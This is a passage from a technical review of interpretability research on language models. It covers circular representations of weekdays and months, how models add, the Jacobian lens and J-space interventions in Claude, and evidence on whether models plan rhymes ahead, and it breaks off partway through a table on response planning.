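Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for such meanings and found none. They built the loop in the same way, but moved the vector at the day's name in layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Equal steps round the loop had little effect near each day and a large effect between days, so the output changed in seven jumps. When they moved the vector at layer 28, near the output, the change was smoother. Few layers remain after that point to amplify or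 suppress a difference, so the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw don't show that the model treats the week as continuous in earlier layers.

Engels and colleagues reported some evidence that the loop is continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved Monday's vector towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues also had the model complete "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday's vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction off the loop changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside the loop.

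When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors moved towards the centre of the loop but stayed close to the direction of one day or the other, so these sentences didn't fill the gaps between days either.

In ordinary web text, vectors for the same day were so widely scattered that they at first seemed to fill the gaps between days. The researchers then put each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted the average of that excerpt's seven vectors. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the loop's radius, leaving seven separate clusters. The context had mostly shifted the whole loop, much as an instruction shifts the vectors of all the stories that follow it.

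Weekdays are especially open to this criticism because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Results for ages or colours might differ. Gupta and colleagues also found that the scores of the weekday tokens cause much of the step pattern, though a weaker version remained when they excluded those tokens.

### Whether the loop does the arithmetic

A circle would be a convenient device for adding days. If each day is a turn of 360°/7, or about 51.4°, then adding four days means turning by 205.7°, and Sunday leads back to Monday without any special rule. A network can compute the turn from products of sines and cosines:

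cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

Earlier research had found that small transformers trained only on this kind of arithmetic do use circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar method in three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For a number a from 0 to 99, they approximated the activation vector as a fixed matrix times nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with circles makes a helix. The circle for T = 10 gives the last digit, and the circle for T = 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

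They tested the helix in GPT-J by running an addition problem with the wrong first number and inserting the fitted vector for the right one. In the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 6.13 for its first nine principal components. They concluded that the models add by rotating the circles, as if turning the hands of a clock. The helix does not capture everything the vectors hold about numbers, and it did worse than the principal components when the task was to divide by five, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation.

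According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B adds days by turning the day into a number, adding with its usual circles for numbers, and turning the sum back into a day, instead of rotating the loop of the week. The table compares the two methods for finding the day four days after Friday, counting Monday as 1 and Friday as 5.

| Circle | Friday | Four | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
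|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 7, the week | 257.1° | 205.7° | 102.9° | day 2, Tuesday |
| Period 10 | 180° | 144° | 324° | last digit is 9 |
| Period 5 | 0° | 288° | 288° | 4, 9, 14 and so on |
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |

A circle with period 7 gives the answer, Tuesday, directly. The other three circles give the last digit of the sum, 9, and circles with larger periods determine the tens digit. After finding the sum this way, the model still has to convert 9 to Tuesday.

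To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues searched for small sets of directions that carry one quantity, such as the starting day, and swapped only that part of the vector between prompts. Just before the feed-forward update in layer 18, swapping the starting day or the number of days at the last position produced the correct new answer more than 95% of the time. Immediately after the update, swapping either of these no longer worked cleanly, but swapping the answer did. However, a probe could not reliably find the loop of the week at that position until layers 22 to 25.

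In the most convincing test, researchers took the relevant part of the vector from "six months after August" and inserted it into an unrelated addition problem. The model tended to answer 14 (8 + 6), or sometimes 114, and never answered with a month. Across such tests, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, which would be the same point on a circle of twelve months because both mean September. When the researchers inserted part of the vector from "6+8=" into a month question, the model answered "February".

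This also helps explain why the model often answers wrongly when the months run past December. When it got a month question wrong, its vectors still contained the correct sum (for example, 30 for twenty months after October) in 63% of tests. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced most of layer 18's addition to 28 of its 14,336 neurons. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two values it computes from the vector. For days, months and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value from the starting point and the other from the number to add, which gives the kind of product the rotation formulas require.

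Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in the study, describes the neurons as a "general-purpose addition module" in its post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The evidence is from a single model and doesn't explain how later layers convert the sum. The researchers also had to make the number circles ten times their normal size to steer the answers reliably, so other parts of the vector probably matter too. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) adds support by reporting that further training on month questions sharpened the circles for periods 2, 5 and 10 but not the others.

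The model calculates with circles, but the loop of the week seems to serve a different purpose. It represents the starting day at that day's position in the prompt and reappears at the last position after the addition, when the model is preparing its answer.

### Where the loops come from

If the model doesn't need the loop for arithmetic, it must get it from somewhere else. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from how often words occur together. They start from word embedding models, simple predecessors of language models that give every word one vector. In these models, the dot product of two words' vectors approximates

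log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words close together. The logarithm is positive when they meet more often than chance would predict. For months, it depends almost entirely on the time between them, so January and February are related in much the same way as June and July. Karkada and colleagues proved that under this symmetry the principal components are sines and cosines of the time of year.

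A toy version for weekdays shows how it works. Suppose a day's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour, 0.2 with days two steps away and 0.1 with days three steps away. The strength of a wave that repeats k times a week is then

λₖ = 1 + 2[0.5 cos(2πk/7) + 0.2 cos(4πk/7) + 0.1 cos(6πk/7)]

which is about 1.35, 0.54 and 0.30 for k = 1, 2 and 3. Each wave has a sine and a cosine and so takes up two dimensions. The first two principal components hold 62% of the variance and show the days as a circle. The remaining 38% lies in four more dimensions, where the days go round two or three times.

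These extra dimensions could explain why the answer jumps when the vector moves along a straight line. In the toy example, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday has a dot product of 0.55 with each of those two days, but 0.35 with Tuesday and Wednesday. If the vectors had only the flat circle, Tuesday and Wednesday would have the highest dot products at the midpoint, and the answer would go through the days in order even along a straight line.

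Karkada and colleagues found that the months still formed a circle in the right order after they deleted all information about how often month names occur with one another from English Wikipedia statistics. The circle remained because words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the time of year, which links the months indirectly. The proofs cover only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes match those inside large language models well.

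Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using a small network that compresses a list of the words in a passage and then reconstructs it. Each month name has its own direction, and the twelve directions form a circle. "Christmas" points roughly the same way as "December", so the presence of one word helps the network reconstruct the other. Overlap between directions improves the result here, whereas the usual theory of superposition treats it as noise.

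This suggests a simpler explanation for the circles in language models, which may consist of ordinary directions, one for each day or month, that overlap because the words appear in similar contexts. Prieto and colleagues call such features presence-coding and contrast them with value-coding features, which hold a quantity such as the cosine of an angle. A plot of either kind can show a circle, but value-coding circles appear even when the inputs never occur together in a pattern, because the network's calculation requires them. In a network trained on modular addition, accuracy was 94% when only the value-coding directions were kept and 3% when they were removed.

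The steering results answer part of this argument, because they show that the arrangement of the days affects the model's output, at least late in the network. Wurgaft and colleagues add that training statistics can't explain the grids, because their layout exists only in the prompt. However, the random walk creates statistics of its own, since neighbouring words repeatedly follow each other.

The results also don't show that the loop is more than seven overlapping directions. In the toy example, the point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday has a dot product of 0.75 with both and at most 0.35 with any other day. A chain of short straight lines from each day to the next would therefore also move the answer through the week in order. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the curve with one long straight line, not with such a chain. Their results are good evidence against steering along that line,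 but they don't rule out a separate direction for each day. The gaps that Gupta and colleagues found between the days fit separate directions somewhat better than a continuous loop.

It is also unclear how far the method extends. In all of these language tasks, the answer comes from a short, fixed list, the effect appears in the next token, and the researchers knew how the answers relate before fitting anything. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal and sycophancy as harder cases. Nobody has a complete list of the forms sycophancy can take or an order for them, and sycophancy may only become clear over a whole paragraph.

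## An unspoken step on the way to an answer

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to connect webs with the number 8. It could first identify the animal as a spider and then retrieve the spider's number of legs. It could also have learned a direct association between webs, legs and 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so we can't tell from the text alone which of these happens.

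Feucht and colleagues found that Llama's vectors contained the sum 14, an unspoken step, while the model processed a question about months. They knew what to look for and had a description of how the model represents numbers. For most questions, researchers need a way to read a vector from the middle of the network without deciding in advance what it might contain.

### Three lenses

Researchers call a method that turns a middle-layer vector into a ranked list of words a lens. The simplest, the logit lens, takes a vector h from an earlier layer and skips straight to the model's last steps:

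logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

Here W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In late layers this is often close to the real prediction. In earlier layers, a concept may point in quite a different direction from the unembedding vector of its word, and the logit lens then produces mostly noise. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spider" appeared among the top words only after layer 26, and "eight" followed at layer 29.

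The tuned lens corrects for the change in directions. For each layer, researchers train a matrix and a fixed vector that convert h into the best possible prediction of the model's final output. But this training rewards predicting the answer early. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, includes a question with the unspoken step "Mars" and the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" at best further down the list. (The researchers number Claude's layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through.) In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the fixed vector, which is the same for every prompt.

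Gurnee and colleagues proposed a third method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which starts from the effect of a small change. If entry j of a vector in layer ℓ at position t increases slightly, each entry i of the final vector at position t′ changes at some rate. The table of all these rates is a Jacobian, and it has d rows and d columns in a model of width d. The J-lens uses the average of many such tables:

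J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

E stands for the average over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, over the positions t in each text, and over the positions t′ from t onwards. To read a vector, researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the same last steps as before:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ were the identity, this would be the logit lens. Apart from the normalisation, the score of token i is vᵢ · h, where vᵢ = J_ℓᵀ wᵢ and wᵢ is the token's unembedding vector. Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. In the Gemma example, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25, words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top.

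The average includes later positions, so the J-lens can pick up words the model might write several tokens later. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts about him at the position of "Jordan", including that he played basketball. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to come up later. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to including later positions, since versions that ignore them do only slightly better than the logit lens.

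### What the averaging removes

A concept's Jacobian in a single prompt mixes the concept's general effect with its use in that prompt. In the question about legs, a slightly stronger "spider" component makes "8" more likely. In most other texts about spiders, it makes the word "spider" more likely at some point. Suppose it raises the score of "spider" by 2 in six texts out of ten, and raises the score of a different word by 2 in each of the other four ("8", "web", "bite" and "silk"). The average is 1.2 for "spider" and 0.2 for each of the other words, so the lens reads the component as "spider".

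The tuned lens lacks this protection. Nanda explains that a fitted prediction includes whatever the model usually works out from a given concept by the end. If questions about spiders often lead to "8", the fit will turn "spider" into "8".

The J-lens applies the same averaged matrix to every prompt, so it is less accurate on any single prompt. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, altered the gradient calculation to obtain a matrix that almost exactly reproduces the model's prediction for one prompt, but is valid only for that prompt.

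Averaging can also remove real effects. If later layers turn a change by 90° to the left in half of all texts and by 90° to the right in the other half, the two Jacobians cancel exactly, although the change has a strong effect every time. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what survives. For a direction v of length one, they showed that

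‖J_ℓ v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

where a is the average size of the effect of a small change along v. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor ρ_τ is high if the effect stays much the same across later positions, and ρ_c is high if it stays the same across texts. A direction with a = 4 and both factors at 0.5 scores 1, while a weaker one with a = 2 and both factors at 0.9 scores 1.62. The J-lens therefore favours concepts with steady, consistent effects, such as the topic of a document, over things that change from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues also warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it, and they show large differences in four open models. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that a few pairs of positions account for most of the Jacobians' size, and proposes discarding the rest as noise.

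To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken step. Of the three lenses, the J-lens ranked the step highest in all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step questions. Removing a J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either other lens. The J-lens needed as few as 10 texts to beat the other two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which the researchers consider an advantage because they want the intermediate steps rather than an early guess at the output.

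### The J-space

A model has many more tokens than its vectors have entries, so some combination of J-lens vectors can build practically any activation vector. To get a useful description, Gurnee and colleagues limit how many they may use. The J-space of a layer is the set of vectors

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

in which no c is negative and at most k of them are above zero, with k usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation vector is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the difference between the two.

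For example, take a plane with J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin, and the vector (3, 1) has the J-space component (3, 0) and the remainder (0, 1). If k is 2, the J-space contains every vector in the plane, so no vector has a remainder. The definition therefore needs a limit on k. The researchers set k to 25 because, for a typical middle-layer vector in Claude, adding more than 25 J-lens vectors improved the approximation no more than adding random ones did.

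The J-lens gives meaningful words only between about layers 38 and 92. In earlier layers its word lists are mostly noise, and in later layers they show the next token. Within this range, the J-space component explained at most about 10% of the variance of the activation vectors beyond what random directions explained. The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human conscious access, but the experiments on reasoning don't depend on this comparison.

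### Exchanging a spider for an ant

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the question about legs, the J-lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers. As with any probe, this shows only that the vector contains the information. To find out whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the vector.

They first write the activation vector as

h = a v_spider + b v_ant + rest

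where the rest is at right angles to both J-lens vectors. The numbers a and b are the vector's coordinates. The swap exchanges them, which amounts to

h′ = h + α(a − b)(v_ant − v_spider)

with α = 1 for an ordinary swap. This is a steering vector whose strength depends on how much more "spider" than "ant" the vector contains at that position.

For example, let v_spider be (1, 0, 0), v_ant be (1, 1, 0) and h be (5, 1, 7). The coordinates of h are 4 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", because 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (1, 1, 0) = (5, 1, 0). Swapping them changes h to (5, 4, 7), leaving the 7 as it was. The coordinates differ from the dot products of h with the two J-lens vectors, which are 5 and 6, because those vectors aren't orthogonal.

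When the researchers made this swap at every position in the prompt, Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6. In another example, Claude had to give the Chinese antonym of the Chinese word for "small". The English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the J-lens, and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". A similar swap could change the rhyme word Claude had planned for a line of verse.

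To see how often this works, the researchers wrote 50 two-step questions and replaced the unspoken step with a random alternative from the same category. The swap moved the matching answer to the top 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet, swapping the intermediate step (such as "spider" for "ant") took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer (such as "8" for "6"), taking the median over the successful cases. The model therefore seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number. If the J-lens vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" some of the vector for "6", swapping the animals would change the answer directly, and both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

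Nanda also raises the possibility that a model represents Paris as a general French direction plus a direction for capital cities. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, it could find the two directions separately and add them, without identifying France as an intermediate step. Nanda thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely for Claude. However, when Nanda and two colleagues repeated the two-step experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. The best evidence for two separate steps still comes from Anthropic's models.

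### A small part of the vector with most of the effect

J-lens vectors are only one way to represent a concept, so for a fairer test of the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each unspoken step without the lens. They averaged the activation vectors over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 two-step questions.

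| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | not applicable | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with re-entry to the J-space blocked | about 85–90% | 6% |

The last row shows a test of whether the remainder works by itself. A change outside the J-space in one layer can cause later layers to add the new concept to the J-space. To block this, the researchers kept resetting the concept's J-space coordinates to their values from the normal run. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through the J-space. But the reset also kept the original concept fully present there, so some of the drop may come from a conflict between the two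 concepts. That would make the remainder look less important than it is.

As in plots of principal components, a direction's variance doesn't show how strongly later layers respond to it, so a direction with a small share of the variance can have most of the effect. Shrinking a model's activity along one direction to a tenth and making every later component ten times as sensitive to it would leave the outputs exactly the same, but would reduce the variance along that direction to a hundredth. Ostrow and colleagues proved that a direction the J-lens picks out can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance.

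Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of difference in sensitivity in Claude. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. In a separate experiment, they checked that the J-space component's greater effect wasn't simply due to a larger change. They had Claude think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and they scaled all their changes to the same size. Swapping the J-space component put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

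The other 90% of the variance seems to hold much of what the model needs for grammar and for keeping track of its place in a text. *J-Space* notes that the 10% figure is a share of the variance, not of the model's dimensions or its information.

### One swap for several questions

If the model has a single working representation of France, the same swap should change the answers to different questions about it. In Claude, swapping "France" for "China" changed the answer for the capital from Paris to Beijing, for the language from French to Chinese, and for the continent from Europe to Asia.

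Gurnee and colleagues then tried countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. Each kind of question had 12 possible swaps, for 192 in all. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength by setting α to 2.

| Category | Successful swaps at ordinary strength |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
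| Number words | 0 of 48 |

In most of the failed swaps, the original answer stayed in first place, often with the intended one further down the list. Swaps worked best when the vector pointed strongly in the direction of the source word before the intervention. This alignment was strongest for countries and weakest for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that differ from the J-lens vectors of the number words. The second explanation would fit what Feucht and colleagues found in Llama, which represents a number as a position on several circles at once.

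*JLence*, an independent code project, repeated the experiment on small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The swap from France to China again changed the capital, language, continent and currency together. The project also applied the swap to questions about Germany, whose answers should not have changed. They stayed the same in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model the capital changed from "Berlin" (probability 0.58) to "Beijing" (0.72). That model's vector for "France" seems to stand for European countries in general, so a successful swap doesn't prove that the direction is specific to its word.

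### Arithmetic in order

If a model solves a longer calculation step by step, its unspoken intermediate results should appear in order before the answer. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the order is 21, then 42, then the answer, 49. In Claude Opus 4.5, the number 21 reached the top of the J-lens list at about layer 71, and 42 reached it about eight layers later. The answer reached the top only in the last few layers.

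Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order without using the J-lens. They averaged the activation vectors from many problems in which the first step had some other value, subtracted the average for problems in which it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This changed the answer when done around layer 71 but had no effect much earlier or later. The same intervention worked on the second step around layer 79, and on the answer itself only in the last few layers.

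They also made J-lens swaps in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing 42 with 63 should give 63 + 7 = 70, while replacing 21 with 63 should give 63 × 2 + 7 = 133. In each case, the expected answer went from a negligible probability to the most likely. Since inserting 63 gave different answers depending on which number it replaced, the swaps can't have worked by pushing the model towards one particular answer. Sonnet's J-space also contained the word "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

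These successes show that the J-lens can find numbers in at least some calculations, even though all 48 swaps of number words failed. But swapping 4 or 17 in this calculation had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space.

### What works without the J-space

In a more drastic test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space altogether. At each position, across a band of layers, they removed the activation vector's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They skipped the vectors for any of the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply delete the answer. With the widest band of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero.

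Sonnet still judged sentiment, found answers in a passage, recognised ungrammatical sentences and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, writing sonnets, completing analogies and answering trivia questions. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell far less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. This makes sense if written steps can replace unspoken ones.

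Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without its J-space. That is too broad, because the model still did well on problems with written working. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks need the J-space. They describe recalling a single fact as automatic, for example, yet performance on trivia questions fell when the J-space was removed.

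*JLence* did not find the same pattern in small models. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing a fixed set of 40 J-lens directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing 40 random directions reduced it by 31.8%. Removing the most active J-lens vectors separately for each input, which is closer to Anthropic's method, did not destroy reasoning in two Qwen models. The effect may appear only in larger models, or it may depend on details of the method that the project didn't reproduce.

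### The Spanish passages

Removing many directions at once can damage a model in ways that are hard to trace, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed a single fact that several tasks share. They gave Claude four kinds of task, each with a short passage in a language that the text never named. When the passage was in Spanish, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's representations at the positions of the question.

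| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

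The questions about the author, greeting and currency are all one kind of task, in which the model infers something from the passage's language. Across eight passages, the model's answers followed the swap on almost every trial when it had to name the language or infer something from it. The swap had little effect when the model had to continue the text or spot a foreign sentence.

The swap shows that Claude's continuation of the passage in Spanish didn't depend on the "Spanish" that appeared in the J-lens. Someone using only the J-lens might easily have concluded that it did, because the J-lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four kinds of task.

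The experiment doesn't show where the continuation gets its Spanish from. The researchers changed only the vectors at the question, so attention could still copy information from the Spanish words in the passage. But the same information was available when Claude was asked to name the language, and it named the swapped-in language instead.

Small open models again behaved differently in *JLence*, where swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the reported language as expected but also made the models continue the passage in fluent French. The project's explanation is that models with up to 9 billion parameters use these directions for nearly everything, while much larger ones have separate routes for automatic and flexible tasks. Nobody has tested this by running the same experiment on models of increasing size.

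### Where the J-lens falls short

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can't name a concept that takes several tokens to write. For a question with the unspoken step "photosynthesis", the closest it came was the fragment "phot". As Barez and colleagues note, a fragment such as "photo" could also belong to quite different words.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged the model's activation vectors at the end of passages where that word would come next, then adjusted the averages to emphasize how each word differs from the others. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with these vectors changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, which the J-lens vectors for fragments of the names couldn't do. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the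 final answer instead of the intermediate step.

Even when every word is readable, the J-lens gives only an unstructured list. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be on it, but nothing shows that the eight legs belong to the spider. Some lists make no sense to the researchers.

The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that swaps will work, because a Jacobian describes the effect of a very small change and a swap replaces a whole concept at many positions and layers. Experiments show that such swaps often work anyway. Nanda expects the errors in J-lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading, because a stronger intervention also amplifies the error.

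Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that much of their approach has precedents. Li and colleagues had already used the logit lens to read the unspoken step of two-step questions and to redirect the answers. Hernandez and colleagues had averaged Jacobians to represent relations, such as the one linking Miles Davis to the trumpet. In later layers, the logit lens also recovers much of the same content as the J-lens.

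The J-lens doesn't work equally well in every model. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda and colleagues reproduced the results on translation and on recognising misspelt words. They couldn't reproduce those on arithmetic and poetry, perhaps because of mistakes in their setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, even with 150 texts instead of 30. The J-lens is normally worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, but here it also did worse on a task that should have suited it.

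*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports another failure of the standard J-lens, which connects each layer to the final output. It didn't give usable readings in Ouro and Huginn, two models that run the same layers several times before they produce a token. The researchers fitted separate lenses that connect each layer to the end of a particular loop. Interventions along the directions from these lenses changed the models' answers as predicted, so the concepts were present in the vectors, but the standard lens's single average over all the remaining loops was too coarse to find them.

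## How much of a response is settled before it is written

Claude completes a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The final vector at the end of the first line has to lie in the answer region of "Prepared", the next word, but needn't contain anything about "fight", which comes five words after that. If the model has already chosen its rhyme, the choice must be in the vectors of earlier layers, which later positions can read through attention.

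### Choosing a rhyme in advance

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the J-lens, which reads a vector by its average effect on present and future words. At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" suggests that the model had already settled on its rhyme, because a rhyme picked only at the last moment would not affect the word before it.

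However, the researchers made the swap at every position, including the one just before "coming". The example therefore shows that the planned word affects the word before it, but not that the model had settled the ending at the line break.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on timing, from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, many of which stand for a recognisable concept. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before the second line began. The researchers then suppressed these features and added one for "green", at one position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened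 at the newline.

The planned word also shaped the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features made "like" more probable, and suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

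Since "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", the 70% measures how strongly the newline can control the ending, not how often the model plans one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned the ending, or their second network may have lacked the features needed to detect a plan.

### Planning in smaller models

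Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, a representation in the model's vectors causes it to produce a particular word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that leads to that word. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning only.

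The choice between "a" and "an" is the shortest case of backward planning. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model has to predict that "accountant" will follow. Among the Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably produced "an" where it was needed, and the smallest always produced "a". Setting the features for the coming noun to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases the model had got wrong made "an" more likely.

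Couplets gave a weaker result. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and amplified those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of up to 60%. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this steering, and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the steered wording didn't lead up to that rhyme any better.

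The analysis suggests this happens because features that detect the approaching end of the second line direct attention back to the first line to copy its rhyme sound. The model can therefore write most of the second line before retrieving that sound.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found even less sign of a plan in open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Strengthening a word's features at the newline made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin had chosen features by the words they promote, which could miss a plan stored in some other form. Jacopin therefore also replaced the entire newline vector, at every layer, with one from a nearly identical poem whose previous line ended in a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines with the replacement and 4 without it.

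That test left the last word of the previous line in place, so the models could still get the original rhyme from that word. The test rules out a plan at the newline that controls the ending by itself, as the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

Model size may explain some of the difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes predict the coming rhyme word better from the newline than from positions within the second line, and that this signal emerges in larger models. But a probe at the newline could be detecting the sound of the word before it, so this is weaker evidence than an intervention. *What's the Plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme across a range of models.

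### Predicting a response from its prompt

Rhymes are unusually easy to plan because the first line leaves only a few candidates. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in ordinary responses. They recorded the vectors at the end of a prompt, let the model answer by greedy decoding, and trained a probe to predict some property of the answer from those vectors. They used chat and base versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

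The table lists the six properties. The last column gives a feature of the prompt that could also predict each one, without any plan.

| Property | What the probe predicts | Score from guessing | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
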